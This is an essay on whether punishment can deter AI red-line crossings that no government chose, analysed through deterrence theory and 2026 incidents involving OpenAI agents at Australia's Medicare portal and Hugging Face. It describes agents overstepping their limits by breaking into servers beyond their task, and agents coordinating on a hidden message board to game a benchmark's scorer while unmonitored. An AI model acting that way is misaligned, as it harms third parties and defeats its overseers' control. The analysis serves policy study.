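# Can Threats of Punishment Prevent AI Red-Line Crossings That No Government Chose?

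## What deterrence by punishment assumes

Deterrence means discouraging another party from doing something by making the act look worse to that party than not doing it. Governments use it to protect red lines, which are publicly stated limits whose violation is supposed to bring consequences. Deterrence requires someone who decides whether to cross the line, and for some crossings by AI systems there is no such person. An AI agent from the American company OpenAI got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 without any government having decided that it should.

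An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Here, a crossing is any act or event that violates a red line, whoever or whatever caused it. An unchosen crossing is a crossing that results from an AI system's behavior and that no government decided on.

### Punishment, denial and assurance

The main distinction in the field is between two methods of deterrence. One relies on the ability to keep an enemy from taking the territory it wants, and the other on the threat to punish it, which during the Cold War meant a threat to use nuclear weapons. The distinction goes back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set out in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) to join the two ideas in its title, which writers on strategy had long kept apart. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy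 during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's explanation of how they differ, which is that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do damage.

More generally, deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment means discouraging it by threatening to penalize the actor afterwards. A bank vault deters robbers by denial, and the threat of prison deters them by punishment. Snyder conceded that nobody can separate the two completely (an army that blocks an invasion also hurts the invader), but they require different things of the government that makes the threat. According to the think tank Defense Priorities (2025), a government that relies on punishment accepts that it may be unable to stop the act and counts on a response painful enough to leave the attacker with a net loss. Punishment usually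 threatens more damage than denial does. In Yamashita's account of Snyder, it is also less likely to be carried out, because a government hesitates to act on a hugely destructive threat against an enemy that can do the same in return.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a slightly different distinction that matters more for AI. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he contrasted brute force with the power to hurt. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt accomplishes nothing directly. It can only make people act to avoid pain, so it needs a victim with something to lose. In his example, a driver who tries to hog the road succeeds only if the other driver values his limbs and has control of his own car. Schelling wrote that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

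Denial, unlike punishment, can therefore still partly work when nobody is making a choice. A login check that shuts out an AI agent works whether or not anything could have discouraged the agent.

Schelling added that every threat needs an assurance, the promise that whoever complies will escape the punishment. Governments tend to forget this second requirement. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, he writes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only alongside the unspoken "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, and may even have a reason to strike first.

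### The basic condition

Let *p* be the chance that punishment follows a crossing, *C* the cost of that punishment to the actor, and *G* what the actor gains by crossing. Punishment deters when

*p* × *C* > *G*

An actor that would gain 10 by crossing a red line and faces a 50 percent chance of losing 30 has an expected loss of 15, so it does not cross. If the chance of punishment drops to 25 percent, the expected loss is 7.5 and the actor does better by crossing. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of punishment is one in three.

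All of these quantities are the target's own estimates. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis defined successful deterrence as convincing an actor that the expected punishment, made up of its perceived cost and perceived probability, outweighs the expected value of the act. A penalty that the target has never heard of, or does not believe in, has no deterrent effect.

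Yamashita reproduces a formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence requires *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*. Here *p* is the chance of retaliation, *C* is the cost to the aggressor, *R* is the damage it expects to suffer and *B* is its benefit. The aggressor enjoys the benefit only if no retaliation comes, so with a total loss of 30 and a benefit of 10, any chance of retaliation above one in four is enough to deter. This suits an invasion that the defender might reverse. The simpler condition, with *B* alone on the right-hand side, fits an intrusion into a computer system better, because an intruder who has copied a database generally keeps the copy however severe the penalty.

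According to Schaub (2009), the target of a threat compares the expected value of complying with that of defying. A threat of denial reduces what the target expects to gain by defying, while a threat of punishment increases what it expects to lose. If better defenses let only half of all attempts succeed, the expected gain in the example falls from 10 to 5, and any chance above one in six of losing 30 will deter.

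Assurance has an arithmetic too, though most statements of the condition leave it out by treating the punishment of the innocent as impossible. Suppose that an actor which does not cross still runs a chance *q* of suffering the same punishment, by mistake or for something it did not do. Crossing is then worth *G* − *pC* to it, and staying put is worth −*qC*. It stays put only if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*

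With *p* at 50 percent and *q* at zero, the threat works as before. If *q* rises to 20 percent, the left-hand side falls to 9, which is less than the gain of 10, so the threat fails even though the penalty is just as heavy and just as likely to follow a crossing.

### Five assumptions

Anyone who relies on this condition takes five things for granted.

1. Somebody chooses. The crossing comes from a decision, and the threat reaches whoever makes it. That is less simple than it sounds, because the same pain can coerce at one level and merely inconvenience at another. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940, which might have frightened Londoners into flight but which meant, for Churchill, late workers and damaged transport. An AI crossing has at least three levels: the home government (that of the country where the developer is based), the developer that trains and runs the model,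 and the agent that picks the steps.

2. The actor controls the outcome, so that a decision not to cross is enough to prevent the crossing. A threat cannot work, Schelling wrote, on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself. The same goes for a demand to halt something already under way. Schelling called that kind of coercion compellence, and it fails if the target has no means of complying before the deadline.

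3. The actor weighs costs and benefits. It need not do so well.

4. The deterring government, the one that issues the threat, can tell who caused the event and whether they intended it. This is attribution. Poor attribution does damage twice over in the formula, since it lowers *p* for the guilty and raises *q* for everyone else.

5. Compliance brings safety, which is the assurance.

Checklists for AI have concentrated on other conditions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that works on the dangers of advanced AI, examines a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects. It lists seven requirements. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing the red line. The deterring side must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and must have both the capability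 and the will to respond, which are parts of *p*. The threatened cost, *C*, must exceed the gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits, which MIRI distinguishes from perfect rationality. The list includes neither control over the outcome nor assurance. That omission makes sense for the case MIRI had in mind, where a government pursues or permits a large project and can call it off, but less sense for an AI agent that strays into somebody else's network during a routine task.

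### Do states calculate like this?

Even where a government clearly does choose, the calculation often goes wrong, as cases collected by Jervis show. Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops into a Cuban civil conflict if anyone raided American property. Both factions thought an intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many expected a limited war ending in a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats to North Vietnam believable, but credibility was not the problem, because the North was willing to fight the war they were threatening. In the terms above, Roosevelt misjudged the sign of *C*, the Japanese underestimated its size, and the Americans in Vietnam did not know how large *G* was.

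Lebow and Stein (1989) argued in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that theorists generally picture a challenger who reasons from means to ends, takes risks for gain, faces no constraints at home and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. In case studies, however, gain-seeking risk-takers were relatively uncommon, and some leaders calculated much as the theory expects but then did the opposite of what it predicts. They concluded that these are theories about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments."

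Lebow and Stein were writing partly against *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal 1989), a defense of the theory in the same journal issue. Achen and Snidal argued that the case studies in several earlier books broke standard rules of inference and were too biased to test anything. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders compute expected values, but thought the theory requires only that leaders' behavior fit the axioms of rational choice. On that reading, a company can satisfy the third assumption without anyone in it calculating expected values, provided its conduct changes when penalties change.

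Researchers who counted cases disagreed about how often deterrent threats work. Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that threats made in defense of a third country succeeded in 34 of 58 crises. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same material, accepted only 10 cases as genuine and found at most two successes. Fearon's explanation is that crises are a skewed sample. A challenger that takes a defender's commitment seriously usually doesn't start a crisis, and one that starts a crisis anyway tends to want its prize badly. Threats issued after the challenge will therefore fail most often when they are most believable, and the counts will miss earlier deterrence that worked because it prevented a crisis.

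This is a good reason to be careful with the AI incidents of 2026. A list of crossings is weak evidence of how many deliberate ones the fear of punishment prevented. An unchosen crossing also isn't a failed threat in the sense that Huth, Russett and their critics debated, because nobody weighed the threat and went ahead anyway. They disagreed about how well leaders choose, not about whether a leader had made a choice at all.

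### Four kinds of crossing

An intrusion by an AI agent can have four different causes. These may look the same on the victim's network, but the differences between them matter a great deal for deterrence.

If a government ordered the crossing, all five assumptions can hold, and whether the threat works depends on the ordinary difficulties that Jervis described. Attribution is the assumption most likely to fail, because the government can say that the system acted by itself. Schelling noticed a human version of this, in which a driver who nudges another car's fender to get past loses less face if he can blame "an impetuous chauffeur."

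The home government may instead have tolerated the crossing, meaning that officials knew what the developer's system was doing, could have stopped it, and chose to let it continue. A threat could still influence that choice. But attribution fails more thoroughly here than when a government orders a crossing, because technical traces may lead to a developer's servers but do not show what officials knew or could have done. If officials could not have stopped the system, control fails as well, and the government did not tolerate the crossing in this sense.

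In the third kind of crossing, the cause is a developer's carelessness. For example, the developer gives an agent more access than the task needs or leaves a run unmonitored, and the agent crosses a line that nobody at the company meant to cross. The first assumption fails because no one decided on the crossing. The second fails in part because the developer affects how likely a crossing is but doesn't determine whether it happens. However, the developer did decide earlier to skip a precaution, which saved time and money. If the deterring government aimed its threat at the developer's home government, the government it threatened didn't make that decision.

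Finally, a crossing may occur despite reasonable care. Choice and control are both missing, and the assurance fails too, because a developer that took such care, or a state that supervised it properly, is punished anyway. *q* is therefore no longer zero. Whether that weakens the incentive to be careful depends on how much care reduces the odds of a crossing. Courts and economists have worked through this calculation for hospitals and oil tankers.

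Some unchosen crossings result from carelessness, and others happen despite care. A deterring government that punishes every crossing as though someone had ordered it breaks its assurance that those who comply won't be punished. But if it excuses every crossing that looks like an accident, other governments have a reason to disguise the crossings they order as accidents. To avoid both problems, it needs to know how much care was taken beforehand, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

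The legal doctrine of "last clear chance," which Schelling borrowed for strategy, holds responsible whichever party had the last opportunity to avoid a collision. With an AI agent, a person's last clear chance may come well before the crossing, when somebody decides what the agent is allowed to access and who will monitor it, or when a government decides whether to require such checks. People weigh the consequences when they make these decisions. The question is whether a threat that cannot deter the crossing itself can still make them take more care beforehand.

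## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, and the offence Australia is considering

### From the intrusion to the announcement

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal AI agent the mundane task of finding figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to the government agency Services Australia. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme, but the portal doesn't hold patients' records. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), it hosts aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, mostly of interest to researchers.

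The best chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, when it was still June 18 in the United States, the date that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. By OpenAI's account, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

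Denial worked at the first agency and failed at the second. No threat of punishment played a part in either result.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. It began to review its agents' past activity only after some of them had attacked several outside platforms in July. By August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on September 24, from New York. According to the transcript in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he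 said that the agent accessed public and non-public files and that there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network.

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. The company had roughly 75 staff in the country and a lobbying firm in regular contact with ministers' offices. A senior government figure told Stone, "They know our phone numbers."

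Nobody at OpenAI decided that an agent should enter the portal, and probably nobody decided that the company should take 54 days to notice. But people at OpenAI knew about the intrusion from mid-August, and each further day without a warning resulted from what they did or didn't do. A threat of punishment could have influenced this second delay by affecting their choices.

### Whom Australia held responsible

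Albanese said he had voiced "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that the government was considering law-enforcement and legislative responses. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, objected most to the late notice. He described the damage as "relatively minor," according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), since the agent had reached aggregate statistics but no individual medical data. OpenAI apologized on September 29 and, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported, promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

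It is unclear whether Canberra also protested to Washington. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, discusses friction between the two countries over technology at length, and mentions a complaint to Altman but none to the US government. Australia had reasons not to involve the US government. The Trump administration was already angry about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news, and had called a newer Australian plan for online safety "censorship."

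There was also a better reason to doubt that the US government was behind the attack. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity showed that they had also tried to get into US government websites, and a government is unlikely to order an attack on its own agencies. Australia therefore had good evidence about a state's intent, which is rare in a cyber incident. Albanese responded to the American cases by pressing for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

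The US government's one relevant choice was to require little of its AI companies. Trump had resisted calls for greater oversight, and his attorney general had said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI. But punishing the government for the Medicare intrusion would have meant punishing it for a general policy because of one event that it neither ordered nor knew about.

That leaves carelessness by the developer, or an accident despite reasonable care. The evidence suggests carelessness but doesn't prove it. OpenAI ran a model without its usual safeguards on the open internet and learned what it had done only from a search of old records. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the July attacks, that the company was not monitoring its tests adequately, and that their warnings went unheeded. But OpenAI said its models had taken "actions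 we did not intend," and no law or official standard in June specified how closely a developer should watch an agent doing desk research.

### Why OpenAI faces no criminal penalty

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, wanted a prosecution. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," he told Reuters. But whether hacking is a crime depends on the state of mind of whoever did it. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains why the obvious charge, Australia's offence of unauthorized access to restricted data, fits AI agents poorly. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can't intend or know anything. A prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intention or knowledge. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when the agent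 did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

American law has the same gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, makes it illegal to access a computer *knowingly* without authorization. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had meant to break in anywhere. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would go after people who create models to commit crimes. None of the companies that disclosed break-ins by their own agents in 2026 would fit that description. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the Justice Department could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly, if it wanted to make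 an example of one.

On November 10 the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly. Hattie's reading is the most likely explanation. Australia's existing offences rest on the first assumption of deterrence, that somebody chooses the act, and they don't work when nobody does.

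His home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the government wanted to stop people from arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded." He was comparing this to careless handling of a gun, which can be a crime even if the person didn't want to shoot anybody, because the law expects people to check whether the gun is loaded.

### The eighteen recommendations

The government had commissioned a review under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) on the day Albanese announced the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included nearly the same question as this report, namely whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate "in deterring AI-driven cyber incidents." On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It withheld the full text at first, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

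PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticized the government's procedures, which agencies had designed and tested for malicious attacks and which did not help officials recognize this kind of incident. It argued that because the market rewards companies for developing more capable systems quickly, regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety," with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct.

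The third recommendation is that the government consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents by a deadline. The fourth concerns protecting developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber attack.

Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider two changes to the criminal law. The first would attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance," so a company could commit a crime even if its models had never hurt anyone. The second would create an offence of failure to prevent harm, which a developer would commit if its AI model did something harmful and the developer had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm."

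The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government rapidly of cyber incidents. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Bot Mutiny cites a list from the Guardian under which companies might also have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage the serious risks of their models, and publish their safety frameworks.

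Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027, and the failure-to-prevent offence is still an option for officials to study. Albanese did not say whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

### Punishing the crossing or punishing the practice

To reduce unchosen crossings, a government can penalize the crossing itself, whatever the developer did beforehand. It can also penalize unsafe practice, such as running agents without supervision, whether or not anything goes wrong. Australia's proposed offence lies between the two. An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences.

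Suppose a developer would have to spend $10 million a year to monitor its agents properly. Monitoring would reduce the chance that they break into a government system in a given year from 4 percent to 1 percent. Half of all break-ins are discovered.

If the government penalizes every break-in it learns of, the careless developer has a 2 percent chance of paying each year and the careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. The condition with assurance, (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*, applies here, and the gain *G* is now the $10 million that the developer saves by skipping the monitoring. Since *p* − *q* is 1.5 percentage points, the penalty *C* has to exceed about $667 million for monitoring to save the developer money on average.

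A failure-to-prevent offence spares the careful developer, provided that courts can recognize care. *q* then falls to zero, which restores the assurance. The necessary penalty falls only a little, to $500 million, because prosecutors must still wait for a rare event and then find out about it.

Now suppose an inspector visits and has an even chance of spotting that the monitoring is missing. A fine of just over $20 million would then be enough. Unsafe practice goes on all year, so an inspector can find it in any week, whereas a break-in may not happen for decades.

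Heavy penalties for crossings could also lead companies to search for them less thoroughly, so that fewer come to light. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the intrusion by searching its own records, and Stone points out that the developer holds nearly all the evidence that a victim needs. If the share of crossings that come to light fell from half to one in ten, the penalty needed in the first calculation would rise from $667 million to $3.3 billion, and raising it would give companies even more reason not to search.

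Harm is also a poor guide to how dangerous the practice was. The agent in the Medicare portal could run commands on a government server but happened to copy very little of importance, so a fine in proportion to the damage would have been trivial. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said they might be more serious in other areas. Even the actual costs are hard to count. When Stone asked how much staff time the investigation had taken and whether the agency had paid for outside help, nobody could say.

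Late reporting is the easiest practice to punish, because it is a choice and the email shows when the report was made. Australia already requires companies to disclose certain cyber intrusions within 72 hours, and Reuters reported that the new rules might set a similar requirement for AI developers whose products cause a breach. If the deadline ran from discovery, OpenAI would have been in violation for most of the 30 days after it found the intrusion, but for none of the 54 days before. A company that doesn't monitor its agents would rarely have anything to report, so the rules would also need to require monitoring.

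The fourth recommendation is in tension with the eighth. Prosecutors will usually depend on a developer's own records to show that it failed to take reasonable steps, so the more the law protects what developers volunteer, the less evidence prosecutors can use in court. But if the law protects nothing, a sensible company lawyer will advise saying as little as possible. One option is to protect only developers who report in time, which would also make staying silent riskier.

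### The British model

The phrase "failure to prevent" comes from British law, where it addressed a similar problem. To convict a company of an ordinary crime, English prosecutors traditionally had to show that someone very senior, its "directing mind and will," was guilty. In a large company, the people at the top could avoid knowing what the sales staff were doing. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 removed the need to prove that they knew. If a person acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company commits an offence unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, limited to large organizations. Australia copied the approach for foreign bribery in 2024.

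The bribery offence has led to some very large payments. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million in 2017 to settle charges that included failure to prevent bribery. Airbus agreed to pay €991 million to the British authorities in 2020, as part of a wider settlement with France and the United States. Both signed deferred prosecution agreements, in which a prosecutor, with a judge's approval, suspends the charges while the company pays and reforms itself. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, was the first company to fight a charge of failure to prevent bribery before a jury. It argued in 2018 that its modest controls were adequate for its size, but the jury disagreed. By then the firm was dormant and had no money, and the court imposed no penalty.

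Large companies prefer to settle and few cases have reached a verdict, so after fifteen years British courts have said little about which procedures are adequate. The fraud offence covers only conduct since September 2025, so it can't yet provide that guidance. The settlements also don't show how many bribes the law prevented, just as a list of AI incidents shows little about deliberate attacks that never took place.

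The legal model also loses a layer of deterrence when a legislature applies it to AI. A person who chooses to pay a bribe can go to prison, and the company's liability adds a second deterrent. With an AI agent, there is no such person, so the company's liability is the only deterrent. The Australian draft wording partly addresses this by referring to an AI model's "harmful conduct," whereas the British acts require that somebody commit a crime. But "harmful" then needs a definition, because it is unclear whether copying a list of file names from a server would qualify.

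Another difference is the burden of proof. British companies must prove that their procedures were adequate, but the Australian wording does not settle whether the company must prove that it took reasonable steps or the prosecution must prove that it didn't. Because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, the burden of proof may decide most cases.

### Fines in Europe and the American states

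Other governments punish poor safety practices directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A provider that neglects these duties risks a fine even if its model has harmed no one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents, but their penalties are far lower.

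| Law | Ground for a penalty | Maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | A bribe on the company's behalf, without adequate procedures | Unlimited fine | In force since 2011 |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | A fraud meant to benefit the company or its clients, without reasonable procedures | Unlimited fine | In force since September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of the provider's duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
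| California, SB 53 | Failure to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report a critical incident | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Australia, recommendation 8 | Harmful conduct by a model, without reasonable steps to prevent it | Not yet set | Under study |

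The American maximums are too low to change developers' behaviour much. In the example above, a $1 million fine would not make a $10 million precaution worthwhile even if inspectors caught every offender, unless they could count many violations at once. Walsh called OpenAI a trillion-dollar company, so a $1 million fine would be one millionth of its value. He doubts that any fine can work on firms of this size ("it's almost impossible to fine them enough") and wants criminal liability for the people who run them. The European formula partly addresses his objection because the maximum fine grows with the company's revenue. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is enough to matter when it decides whether to pay for monitoring.

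The state laws also set the threshold for reporting too high. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents," meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that copies health statistics falls far below these thresholds. The magazine concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' earlier break-ins, some of which outside researchers uncovered first. These thresholds suit a law about catastrophes, but they work poorly for deterrence because only small incidents happen often enough to show which developers are careless.

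### A foreign developer

OpenAI's headquarters, its staff and the computers on which it trains its models are mostly outside Australia. An Australian inspector can't simply walk in, and an Australian court can't easily collect money from a company that ignores its orders.

The British record is moderately encouraging here. Section 7 covers any company that does part of its business in the United Kingdom. Airbus has its legal seat in the Netherlands, and its settlement concerned bribes in Asia and Africa, but it had a large British business to protect. OpenAI has a smaller but growing business to protect in Australia. It has customers, an office and a partnership with the Australian company NextDC for a 612-megawatt data center in Sydney, which still needs planning approval from the state. Reuters reported that planners may now give more weight to whether a company benefits the community.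 The rapid review seems to reflect similar reasoning, since its second recommendation is to keep encouraging AI firms to set up research and training in Australia "in order to maximise leverage."

But a government that has courted a company's investment, and wants more of it, will find it harder to impose the fine. The threat is also weakest against a developer that does no business in Australia, although its agents can reach a government server just as easily.

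### What counts as a reasonable step

A law that punishes poor practice needs a standard of good practice. Walsh suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is sound advice for many tests, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching on the internet and couldn't have done its job offline. More plausible standards would be to give internal agents the same safeguards as public models and to monitor them as they work, so that somebody can stop an agent when it starts probing a server. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers better evidence than the Medicare case on whether these measures would reliably restrain an agent.

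If regulators write the list in detail, it will go out of date within months, and companies will be tempted to do only what it requires. A developer could install monitoring software and keep the records without anyone reading them. If inspectors in the earlier example therefore catch only one careless developer in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million, five times as much as before. Letting companies write their own frameworks, as SB 53 does, keeps the rules current but rewards companies that promise little. Australia plans to rely on independent evaluation, which requires evaluators who can tell whether safeguards work. The day after the announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents the country's technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.

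The standard also changes with what developers know. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the problem to owning a tiger. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what follows, even if he didn't intend it, because he knew what a tiger might do. In June 2026 OpenAI could still say that it had not expected a research agent to attack a statistics portal, although its employees' warnings would weaken that claim. By the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their own models, and it had become very hard for any large developer to claim that such an attack was a surprise.

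On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a claim requires a court to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen and what it could have done about it, but not whether anyone at the company wanted the break-in.

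## The Hugging Face break-in: who controls what AI agents do

California's case against OpenAI depends partly on how much difference more care would have made, and so does any threat aimed at developers. In the earlier example, monitoring reduced the yearly chance of a break-in from 4 percent to 1 percent, and a penalty of about $667 million for each discovered break-in made monitoring worth paying for. If monitoring reduced the chance only to 3.9 percent, the penalty would have to be $20 billion, and nearly as many break-ins would still happen.

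The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case for studying who controls what AI agents do. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published technical accounts, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from each other, and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face.

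Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed once they found a way to communicate with one another.

Two of the outside researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to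 release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The investigators disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." On all these accounts, the agents broke into a real company as a by-product of trying to pass a test.

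Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part. As far as anyone can tell from the reasoning that the models write out as they work, these agents often knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave more weight to helping the other agents. (Words like "wanted" and "expected" are shorthand here for what that text states.) Some agents refused. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminology to the year's incidents, quotes one whose reasoning called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

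### Six weeks of warnings

Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and inside Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

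OpenAI says that its leaders in charge of incident response did not realize in early July that the agents were communicating, or how much that mattered. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

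OpenAI had also deliberately switched off several safeguards, including the classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous hacking in its public products. It had a good reason, because a test of how well a model can hack is useless if a classifier blocks the hacking. But that doesn't explain why so little monitoring replaced the classifiers. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some internal agents, but it concentrated on those that write code for its staff and gave research runs less attention. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

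This looks like developer carelessness. People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests, and doing so would have delayed a research program somewhat. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

A penalty could have changed those decisions, probably by influencing the people who write the company's rules rather than by frightening the staff on call on June 27. Under rules that OpenAI introduced after the attack, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule had applied in June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the run was safe to continue, rather than decide whether it was bad enough to stop.

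### How much difference care makes

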